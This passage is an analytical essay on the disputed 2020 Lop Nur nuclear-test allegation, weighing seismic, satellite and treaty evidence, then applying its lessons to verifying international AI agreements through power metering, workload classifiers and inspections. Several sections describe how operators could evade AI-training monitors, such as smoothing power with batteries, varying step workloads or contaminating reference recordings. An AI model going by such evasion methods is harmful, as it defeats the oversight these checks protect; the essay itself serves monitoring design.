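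"Probable" is a retreat from "very little possibility", and neither phrase covers the whole accusation, because an explosion breaks the test ban only if it is nuclear, which seismic waves can't show. In Geneva, Space War reported, Yeaw estimated the yield at 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion or 5 tonnes for a conventional one, assuming hard rock around the charge. Either would produce the same signal. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could account for the shaking. He said nothing published about the signal was specific to an explosion, to a nuclear device or to the Chinese test site.

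China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said it was a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated both points on 23 February. The denial is weak evidence, as Russia's was in 1997, but Russia also gave a location that others could check. The Chinese statements quoted by Liang and AP include no comparable detail.

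### Two statements from Vienna

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a statement, which Rodgers and Bermudez quote, that his network had found nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time in question. He added that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, the day Yeaw gave the time and magnitude, Floyd said in a second statement that the CTBTO had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at 09:18, but could not assess their cause with confidence from its own data.

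In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds the change puzzling and wonders whether the US government had been in touch with the CTBTO in between. There may be a simpler explanation. The Reviewed Event Bulletin lists only events that enough stations recorded, so a faint signal at one station would not qualify. Staff who searched the bulletin on 6 February would have found nothing at 09:18. Once Yeaw had named the minute and the station, they knew where to look in the raw data.

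The two statements are compatible, because a signal too weak to interpret is not one "consistent with" a nuclear test. But the first was easy to misread. Batool (2026), in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, writes that the organisation "publicly rejected the claim". Floyd had said only that his network detected no sign of a test, and the network can't reliably identify explosions below about 500 tonnes. A null result is therefore good evidence against a well-coupled one-kiloton test but almost no evidence against a 10-tonne test.

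### Where the event was

The CTBTO's published positions for the two 2020 events, 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E, are about 59 km apart. The study *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* places that earthquake at 41.88° N, 88.10° E, about 25 km northwest of the test site's tunnels. The 2020 positions are therefore about 140 and 130 km southeast of the tunnels. Osugi also puts them well over 100 km from the site.

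This case looks similar to the Kara Sea event, but the 2020 positions are much less certain. NORSAR, which found the 09:18 signal independently, warned on 19 February that "the precise epicentral location cannot be tightly constrained". From Makanchi, roughly 870 km away, the two published positions differ mainly in direction, by less than four degrees. An error of that size is quite possible for a faint signal at a single array, so both events may have come from the same place.

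According to Science, two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse has to happen where the explosion did, so the published coordinates of the two events would rule one out if they were exact. But the coordinates have errors of tens of kilometres, so a collapse remains possible.

The distance from Makanchi is a better test of the American claim than the direction. The directions from the station to the tunnels and to both published positions differ by no more than about three degrees, but the tunnels are about 740 km away, 125 to 140 km closer than either published position. At the rate that applied to the Kara Sea event, a tenth of a second per kilometre, the gap between the P and S waves would be 12 to 14 seconds longer for the published positions than for the tunnels. Even a poor reading should distinguish the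 two, provided that the S wave is visible. If the United States published its reading, with a margin of error, other seismologists could check whether the event was at the test site.

### Strong P waves at one station

The best public evidence for an explosion is that the P waves at Makanchi were strong compared with the S waves. The Kara Sea event had the opposite pattern. NORSAR confirmed the measurement and said it can be consistent with an explosion, but that earthquakes can look the same, "particularly when observations are limited to a single high-quality station". NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that the signal was also weak and that a natural event remained possible.

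The reservation about a single station is serious. An earthquake sends its P waves most strongly in some directions and S waves in others, so a station in the wrong place will record strong P and weak S from an ordinary earthquake. The rock along the path can have the same effect, as it did for the 1998 event near Bear Island.

An example with invented numbers shows how much additional stations would help. Suppose 80% of explosions and 10% of earthquakes produce a P/S ratio this high at any one station. The reading at Makanchi then multiplies the odds of an explosion by 8. Similar readings at three stations in different directions would multiply them by 512 if the errors were independent. If an event initially had a 1% chance of being an explosion, the Makanchi reading alone would raise that to about 7%, while the three readings together would raise it to more than 80%.

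Ringdal's objection about Novaya Zemlya also applies to Yeaw's comparison with historic explosions. The ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. Here, though, the objection may help the American argument. Ringdal's limited data suggested that smaller explosions have lower P/S ratios, so a high ratio from a tiny event is harder to dismiss as an effect of its size. The direction and the path remain better reasons for doubt.

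The earthquake of February 2022 could be distinguished from a test because more records of it were available than of the 2020 event. Stations in central Asia and as far away as Alaska recorded it clearly. Its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past tests, and a moment tensor showed almost none of the change in volume that an explosion would have produced. Without these records, a suspicious observer might have taken it for a test, since it was closer to the tunnels than either published location of the 2020 event. The data now public do not allow the same analysis of the 2020 event.

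### Searches that found nothing

Several people looked for traces of the alleged test before Yeaw had named the time and the station. NPR (2026) reported on 11 February that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, had searched public seismic data for 22 June 2020 and found no sign of an explosion near the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez searched several geological databases and also found none. Such catalogues rarely list events as small as magnitude 2.75 in western China, so the searches could have ruled out only a much larger signal.

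Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They drew no conclusion, because China could have used another part of the large site, or the tunnel could have hidden any activity. Two images taken three months apart also would not show vehicles that came and went in between. Still, the result contrasts with the visible preparations at Novaya Zemlya in August 1997.

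The seismologist Ivan Kitov did the most thorough search. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, he reprocessed IMS data from 21 to 23 June for a region of about 800 by 700 km. The treaty's data centre normally detects a signal when the ground motion suddenly becomes stronger than the noise. Kitov instead searched the data for stretches with the same shape as recordings of 76 past events, which can reveal signals about ten times weaker. He found 30 events in the three days, only one of which was in the data centre's bulletin.

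That one event happened on 22 June at 10:38 GMT, 80 minutes after the alleged test and more than 200 km from the site, so it was not the alleged test. Its magnitude was 3.87. Rodgers and Bermudez evidently found the same event in the USGS catalogue and also set it aside. The USGS gives its depth as 10 km and the data centre gives zero, so neither depth is very reliable.

Kitov worked from the date alone and did not single out a signal at 09:18. At regional distances, his method finds only events within several kilometres of an earlier event whose recording it uses as a pattern. He took his patterns from the bulletin for 2003 onwards, after China's last acknowledged test, so the method could easily have missed a small explosion in a tunnel. Software made all 30 detections, and an analyst still needs to review them.

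Kitov's results do show that many events in the region appear in no bulletin. He attributes most of the 30 events to open-pit mining and other industry. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, nearly twice as many as an even spread would give, and the signal at 09:18 fell within those hours. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a mining blast if Yeaw is wrong about the single shot, though a weapons laboratory would probably also operate during working hours.

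A more promising approach would use recordings of China's past nuclear tests as the patterns. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory wrote that this might detect new explosions as small as a few tons at known test sites. A close match at Makanchi would be strong evidence for the location and the source.

### What decoupling does to the evidence

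Decoupling muffles an explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity, so a weak signal, or none at all, does not prove that any explosion was tiny. The American accusation depends on decoupling. For a device packed tightly into rock, Yeaw gave a yield of 10 tonnes, Osugi reports a range of 3 to 15 tonnes from NORSAR, and Dando told NPR "perhaps tens of tons". Dando said the same signal could come from an explosion of hundreds of tons, or even a kiloton, in a cavity.

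The possible yield of a decoupled explosion depends on the rock. Liang cites the National Academies' 2012 report, in which the strongest recorded decoupling factor is 70, in salt, and the expected factor in hard rock is 20 to 40. Applied to 10 tonnes, these factors give 700 tonnes in salt and 200 to 400 in hard rock. Kitov reports factors of only 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, which would give 50 to 100 tonnes here. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because of its salt lake, but China carried out its past tests there in granite and other rock, so the lower figures seem more realistic.

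The difference matters militarily because, according to the same report, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve implosion designs. China has a stronger motive than the other large nuclear powers to seek such knowledge, since it has carried out 45 known tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and is expanding its arsenal quickly.

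But decoupling also makes the charge very hard to refute. It could explain both why Lewis found no signal in February and why the signal officials later disclosed was weak. Because decoupling fits either result, neither gives much support to the claim that China muffled a larger test. That claim has to rest on other evidence, such as intercepted conversations or images of the equipment. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had any. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes the charge seriously, partly because secret intelligence may support it and partly because China has been so active at the site.

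The activity at Lop Nur is some evidence for DiNanno's claims. Satellite images show new tunnels and tall drilling rigs, and Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told Science that two recent shafts were "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. As at Novaya Zemlya, however, permitted experiments need tunnels too, and the United States conducts its own in tunnels in Nevada. Much of the construction also took place after June 2020, so it is more relevant to DiNanno's claim about preparations than to his claim about a past test.

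Even if there was a nuclear yield, it might have been accidental. Rodgers and Bermudez recall that an American safety experiment in December 1957, which should have produced almost no yield, released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. They overstate the gap in the treaty when they argue that it has no agreed definition of a nuclear test. The text contains no technical definition, but as Liang notes, the negotiating states all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. A VCDNP (2026) briefing likewise treats experiments that cross this line, however small, as violations. The ban would therefore cover even an accidental explosion, although an accident would change what one should conclude about China's intentions.

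### What could settle it

Radioactive debris would show whether the explosion was nuclear, which seismology can't. No government has reported detecting any. An American aircraft equipped to sample the air might have collected some in June 2020, and if so, the US government could still publish the result. It is too late to collect any now, because the xenon isotopes that monitors look for decay within days or weeks. In the North Korean case of 2010, by contrast, monitors detected isotopes but there was no accepted seismic signal.

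China could also supply better seismic evidence. Its earthquake administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to outsiders, and Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets". Some recordings have reached foreign researchers. KRDO describes a December 2020 technical report that used data from stations in China to improve test monitoring. Records from a few stations east and south of Lop Nur would fix the event's location and show whether the P waves were strong in every direction. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its Nevada site. This is a fair complaint about transparency, but China has refused for years and would have reasons to refuse whether or not it had tested.

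If the treaty were in force, the United States could demand clarification and then an inspection. Osugi lists the relevant paragraphs of Article IV as 29 to 33 on consultation and clarification, 34 to 67 on inspections, and 68 on confidence-building measures. The Executive Council, which would receive a request for an inspection and need 30 of its 51 members to approve it, does not exist yet. The United States and China, the country it accuses, are both among the nine states whose missing ratifications keep the treaty from entering into force.

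Under the treaty, an inspection could have covered at most 1,000 square kilometres, too small an area to include both of the positions the CTBTO published. A search around either one would not have come near the tunnels. The United States would have had to choose an area, and the tunnels would have been the obvious choice if it trusted its own estimate of the location. Inspectors there could look for cavities by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending artificial vibrations through the ground. According to Science, the CTBTO planned to try out such instruments in an exercise in Namibia in 2026. These methods can find an old cavity, but without debris they can't show that the explosion in it was nuclear.

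Osugi suggests that another treaty measure, advance notice of large chemical explosions, might have prevented the suspicion. But that measure applies to explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and an unmuffled conventional charge producing this signal would have been about 5 tonnes.

The two governments could do some of this without the treaty. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the day after Yeaw's speech, and Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Novaya Zemlya and the Nevada site. Meanwhile, on 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The story repeated the charge and the denial but reported no new evidence about 2020.

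### Compared with 1997

PISM reports that independent experts soon cited the Kara Sea event as a reason to doubt the charge against China. Some differences between the two cases strengthen that doubt, and others weaken it.

| | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nur, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | About 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Location | Five estimates, all at sea and at least 95 km from the site of the 1990 test | Two uncertain positions about 130 and 140 km from the tunnels; Washington says Lop Nur |
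| Stations | Three primary stations at first, 23 in the later study | One with a good record |
| P/S ratio | Low, as for an earthquake | High, as for an explosion |
| Visible work at the site | Months of activity, including that day | No change in two images of one area |
| First accusation | Four days after the event | Five years and seven months after the event |

The strongest argument against the charge in 1997 was the location, because stations on several sides of Novaya Zemlya placed the event under the sea. That argument is not available for the 2020 event. Its published coordinates point away from the test site, but NORSAR's warning means that they can't exclude it. The P/S ratio was modest evidence against a test in 1997, but it is modest evidence for one in 2020. Given these two differences, Washington's mistake in 1997 doesn't show that it is wrong about 2020.

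Haste would not explain an error in the assessment of the 2020 event. The CIA issued its 1997 alert within two days, while the analysts of the 2020 event had more than five years, in which they could have compared the signal with many others and checked it against later intelligence. PISM adds that members of Congress with access to the assessments have not disputed them, and infers that the analysts were highly confident. But the CIA also expressed very high confidence in its August 1997 alert, which was wrong.

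A long delay also creates a risk that the analysts found this signal by searching years of data for suspicious ones. Such a search would be bound to find some. Suppose Makanchi records 50 small earthquakes a year from around Lop Nur, and 10% of earthquakes look like explosions at a single station. Five years of records would then contain about 25 false candidates. An explosion-like signal would be much stronger evidence if an intercepted message or an image had already pointed the analysts to the afternoon of 22 June. The public evidence doesn't show how they found the signal, and the answer could change the odds that it was an explosion more than any refinement of the P/S ratio.

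The political setting also differed. In 1997 the Clinton administration was about to ask the Senate to approve the test ban, and its accusation against Russia damaged its own case. The 2026 charge against China suited the Trump administration's policy. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before he turned to China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired the day before DiNanno's speech, and Washington wanted China in the next agreement. According to Batool, the charge could be used to press China to negotiate and to justify American tests.

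A motive to accuse China is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show whether China tested. Officials in 1997 raised a false alarm even though they had good reason to avoid one, so an accuser that stands to gain may likewise be right.

US officials still disagree about what would follow from the charge. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the new American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. AP reports that Yeaw later said "equal basis" ruled out a return to huge atmospheric tests but implied a response to what others had done. He told his audience to look to China and Russia for the standard. On that reading, the size of the explosion the United States may set off depends partly on what one station in Kazakhstan recorded in June 2020. Osugi notes that Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, responded to Trump's announcement by proposing preparations for nuclear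 tests and said that Novaya Zemlya could host them at short notice.

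## Ambiguous indicators under an agreement on AI

No treaty in force both limits AI development and provides for checks on compliance. Governments that negotiated one would face the same problem as test-ban monitors, because most of the signs they could watch, such as a data centre's power use or a large order of chips, also have innocent explanations.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the agreements on nuclear proliferation, arms limits and testing. It finds that the strongest monitoring system for each kind of agreement is not known to have missed a serious violation. False alarms like the one over the Kara Sea event don't count as failures in this review, so negotiators can't use it to estimate how often monitors of AI would suspect an innocent operator.

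*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four co-authors, proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some outside them and some that rely on staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends verification to bans on certain research, and defines it as anything that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is keeping the rules. By that definition, verification changes a party's estimate of how likely a violation is, but need not prove a violation or rule one out.

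Most of the technical work concerns training, in which developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data. A typical rule would limit large training runs but allow inference, the running of finished models. Both use the same specialised chips (GPUs), often in the same building.

### Power, heat and chip purchases

A large data centre is hard to hide because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and several proposals include infrared satellite surveillance. But heat shows only that a building uses a lot of power. Data centres used for cryptocurrency mining, film rendering or weather forecasting can look the same from above.

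A meter on the supply cable can help distinguish training from ordinary inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Ordinary inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive at random. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre's power use and wrote software that follows the rhythm even when its pace drifts. From five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

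At that rate, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The team combined the periods into a running test, which raised only 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent operation. An operator could try to hide by varying the amount of work in each training step. The best version escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small-scale experiment it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

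These false-alarm rates apply only if innocent sites run ordinary inference. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that involve no real training but have a similar rhythm. One was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and another was the cycling of a power controller. They tested the loads with three detection rules, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and each rule classified each load as training in at least 97% of recordings. A company that runs a large batch of documents through its model overnight might produce a similar pattern.

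Monitoring can also miss a real training run, because batteries between the meter and the chips can smooth out the rhythm in its power use. An operator might install them to hide training, or because the local grid can't cope with the swings.

Total energy is a poor guide to how much computing took place, since the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on the work an operator could hide:

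hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use. Suppose each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, each hidden operation uses at least 0.5, and declared work fills half the machine's capacity. Even with no uncertainty about overhead, the meter reading can't rule out hidden work filling the other half.

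In measurements on real chips, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the capacity in the worst case. It can exceed the capacity because it may use a faster number format than the declared work. The limit fell to 0.059 times the capacity when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the rules restricted the operator in other ways. A power reading alone is therefore weak evidence of how much computing was done, but it becomes useful when inspectors can check the declaration against it.

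Chip purchases show how much computing capacity a company is acquiring, but not how it will use it. A cloud company may place a huge order to serve more customers, replace old equipment or stock up before an export rule changes. A missing chip may have been resold, scrapped or recorded under the wrong address. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one way to check a chip's location, by measuring how quickly it answers messages from trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km from the server. A slow reply is ambiguous because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay.

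### Declared work and workload classifiers

An inspector can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors compare a chip's activity with a stored signature of each permitted kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single GPU with a sensor clamped around its power cable. The software learned the current pattern when the chip read prompts, generated text or sat idle. It then detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of tests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

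One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if the observed rate is about right and each chip has its own monitor, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a rule for combining the alarms before they could conclude anything about the whole site.

An alarm of this kind means only that the work differs from what was declared. Non-AI software kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and an unannounced repair or a new product could presumably set it off too. Signatures also go out of date. With a signature taken from a few minutes of text generation, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

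Workload classifiers are designed to detect AI training directly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one that uses readings from the chips themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. Across nine types of GPU, it recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. When training was disguised in ways that were new to the classifier, detection fell to 43% in the hardest case. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work on one GPU, using an external sensor.

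Such figures hold only for work like that in the sample. When Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings, the version hardened against disguises flagged every recording of a chip reading prompts, an innocent activity. The other version flagged 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one form of hidden training. Seismologists had the same difficulty with the P/S ratio.

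### Capability gains and insider reports

An agreement, such as one that limited the use of AI to automate AI research, might also treat unexpectedly fast progress as a warning sign. Such a sign can be hard to interpret. For example, on 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

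Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of model improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

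METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. More computing power, better data or training aimed at the tests could also raise the scores. An inspector who saw only the rising curve could not tell which of these had caused the rise.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, though it would have let others test METR's reasoning.

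A fixed threshold made the ambiguity worse. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainties were too large for anyone to know whether the true value was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

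Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the public a simpler version of the finding, that development was moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the range of 1.3 to 3, but also wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

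Insiders might know why a developer's progress has sped up, and several proposals include protected channels for whistleblowers. However, an employee who sees only part of a project may mistake permitted work for a violation, and a resentful one may invent a violation. The proposals discussed here include no measured error rates for such reports. Even honest insiders can misjudge how fast research is going. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

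### Where the seismic comparison holds and where it fails

In monitoring both nuclear tests and AI, innocent events vastly outnumber violations, so even an accurate detection method produces mostly false alarms. Suspicion also depends heavily on context. Satellite images of work at Novaya Zemlya made a small earthquake look like a nuclear test, and a power signal that would pass unnoticed at a cloud provider might cause alarm at a military site. Officials would also want quick answers about AI, since a rival might gain an advantage while they waited.

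Physics is less helpful for distinguishing AI training from inference. Explosions and earthquakes tend to produce different waves wherever they happen, whereas training and inference consist of much the same arithmetic in a different arrangement. Rahman and Tajdari do point to one physical constraint, that the extra backward pass in a training step takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. But an operator can use just as much energy by running a finished model on more data. Some training methods also spend much of their time generating text, as inference does.

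It is even harder to tell from sensor readings whether an AI training run breaks the agreement. Two runs with identical power signals may produce a weather model and a dangerous weapon-design tool. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance.

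Seismologists could also compare a new event with many past nuclear tests, although very few of those were small. AI has no archive of real violations because there is no agreement to violate. This gap is in one respect easier to fill than the shortage of small explosions, because a test ban forbids new explosions but researchers can stage as much hidden training as they like. However, the staged examples include only the tricks that researchers have thought of, and a government with a large budget may think of others.

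An AI agreement would also have fewer independent sensors to rely on. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in several countries could record the 1997 Kara Sea event without Russia's permission. Inspectors can install a power meter only if the operator's government lets them. Several meters at one site may also all miss the same thing, such as power drawn from a battery.

Finally, chips and training methods change within a few years, and what counts as normal changes with them. Earthquakes under the Kara Sea, by contrast, probably looked much the same in 1997 as in 1986. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one type of data-centre GPU was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but classifiers trained on consumer GPUs often fell below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A monitoring agency would have to keep measuring its error rates as the equipment changed.

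The comparison is also imperfect because inspectors under an AI agreement could, with the right records, re-run a computation and check whether the result matches, while nobody can repeat an earthquake. They could also count the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missiles and bombers, as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty is a good model for keeping track of chips, but test-ban monitoring is a better model for judging what the chips are doing.

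### A classifier at 500 sites

Suppose an agreement covers 500 data centres, two of which are secretly training a banned model. A classifier assesses each site once a month. The example uses the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on individual runs, though the rates for whole sites could be quite different.

The classifier would catch both violators almost every month, but it would also flag about 15 of the 498 innocent sites. By the odds rule, a flag raises the chance of a violation from 1 in 250 to roughly 1 in 9. If the violators disguised their work well enough to reduce the detection rate to 43%, the chance after a flag would be about 1 in 19.

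Repeating the test would help only if its errors were random. If a site's two results were independent, requiring two flags would almost eliminate false alarms, but a site that regularly runs batches of inference that look like training would be flagged every time. A different kind of check would be more useful, such as having inspectors re-run samples of the declared work at each flagged site. The last row of the table assumes that they do this and, using invented figures, that the check catches 90% of violators and wrongly implicates 5% of innocent sites.

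| Rule for raising an alarm | Innocent sites flagged per month | Violators caught, of 2 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 15.2 | 1.98 | 11% |
| One flag, violators use the best disguise | 15.2 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Two flags, random errors | 0.5 | 1.96 | 81% |
| Two flags, same errors each time | 15.2 | 1.98 | 11% |
| One flag, then a re-run of declared work | 0.8 | 1.78 | 70% |

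In the second row, a clean result would also be weak evidence of compliance. If the test misses disguised training 57% of the time, an unflagged site still has about a 1 in 420 chance of being a violator, compared with 1 in 250 before the test.

### What this implies for the design of an agreement

Because about eight of every nine flagged sites would be innocent, a single flag would justify questioning the operator but not accusing it. The agreement could therefore set a low threshold for asking the operator to explain and a much higher one for telling other governments that a violation is likely. Rahman and Tajdari note that their classifier's threshold can be changed without retraining, and that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud provider checking its own customers. Accepting more false alarms makes sense as long as the regulator treats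 a flag as a reason to look more closely.

Kimpson suggests treating an alarm the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, treats an "anomaly". An anomaly starts an investigation but doesn't imply that anyone broke the rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends the same sequence for smuggled chips, with enforcement only after an investigation confirms a violation. Using a neutral word is also valuable in itself, given how much damage the phrase "explosive characteristics" did in 1997.

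The people who collect the measurements should not decide what they mean for relations between states. The test-ban system already separates these roles, and governments that receive the original data can notice when an official summary contradicts it. Sharing the original data is harder for AI because it may reveal commercial or military secrets. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a partial solution. Anthropic could redact evidence, but METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. An inspectorate could make the same disclosures for each conclusion and show the full evidence in confidence to experts from a few governments, including the accused one.

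Reference data need as much protection as the sensors. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 clean ones used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of secret training. The monitor raised no extra alarms, so nothing looked wrong. Inspectors should watch operators record their permitted work, repeat the recordings on different days, and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor detects it. The known training must resemble the kind of hidden training that is hardest to detect, because the contaminated monitor still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time.

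Each site would also need a list of its harmless quirks, such as a power controller that cycles at a regular rate. Gravitational-wave astronomers keep similar lists for their instruments. But an operator who knows the list could disguise training as one of its entries, so a match should lower suspicion without ending the inquiry.

The second channel should fail for different reasons from the first. Re-running the declared work or monitoring the traffic between chips might meet this condition, but another power meter wouldn't. Weak signs such as heat, chip orders and a rumour from an employee are closer to one piece of evidence than three if they all result from a company's expansion.

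An agreement should also specify how to withdraw a charge. In 1997 the CIA was reluctant to rule out an explosion without proof of an earthquake, and the suspicion lingered for months. A better rule would close a case after a fixed period, say 30 days, unless a second channel had supported the charge. The accused state would not have to prove an innocent cause, and the body that announced the suspicion would have to announce the closure just as publicly.

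A site could still be in violation after its case was closed. In the example, a flagged site that passes the second check has about a 1 in 70 chance of being a violator, up from an initial 1 in 250. Inspectors could reasonably visit it sooner than other sites, but a government that kept publicly accusing such sites would be wrong about 70 times for each time it was right.

### When confirmation is too slow

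The most serious objection to this caution is that AI may be advancing too quickly for it. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. Seismologists did not publish a good depth estimate for the 1997 event until 2002. A government that waited even a few months for comparable certainty about a rival's training run might find that the run had finished and the model was already in use.

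For hidden training, much of the delay is avoidable. Experimental monitors can detect it within seconds or hours, and re-running a sample of the declared work can be quick if the operator has kept the records. Negotiating access after an alarm would be the slow part. Baker recommends building an incomplete monitoring system early, with legal powers that let governments expand it quickly if they later want to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the nuclear inspection regime took decades to build, which is a reason to settle the procedures before anyone needs them.

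Governments could also take temporary steps while the facts are uncertain. Under a rule agreed in advance, a flagged site might have to preserve its records and pause the suspicious work for two days. In the example, 15 innocent sites a month would lose a total of 30 site-days, or 0.2% of all site-days. That loss is modest if pauses are automatic and carry no accusation. A pause would do more harm if a hospital or a phone network depended on the site, so the rule would need exceptions, and a violator would try to qualify for them.

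Acting faster on weaker evidence has its own risks, because a government that believes its rival is cheating may restart its own banned work. In the example, the suspected site would usually be innocent. Waiting can also do very little harm, as it would have in August 1997.

These replies are much weaker for capability gains. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and would still not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. There is no quick second check for such a number. An agreement that used it as a trigger would force governments either to act on a very wide range or to wait while the pace changed again. A safer agreement would attach obligations to things inspectors can check within days, such as training runs and chip inventories, and use signs of faster progress only to decide where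 to look first.
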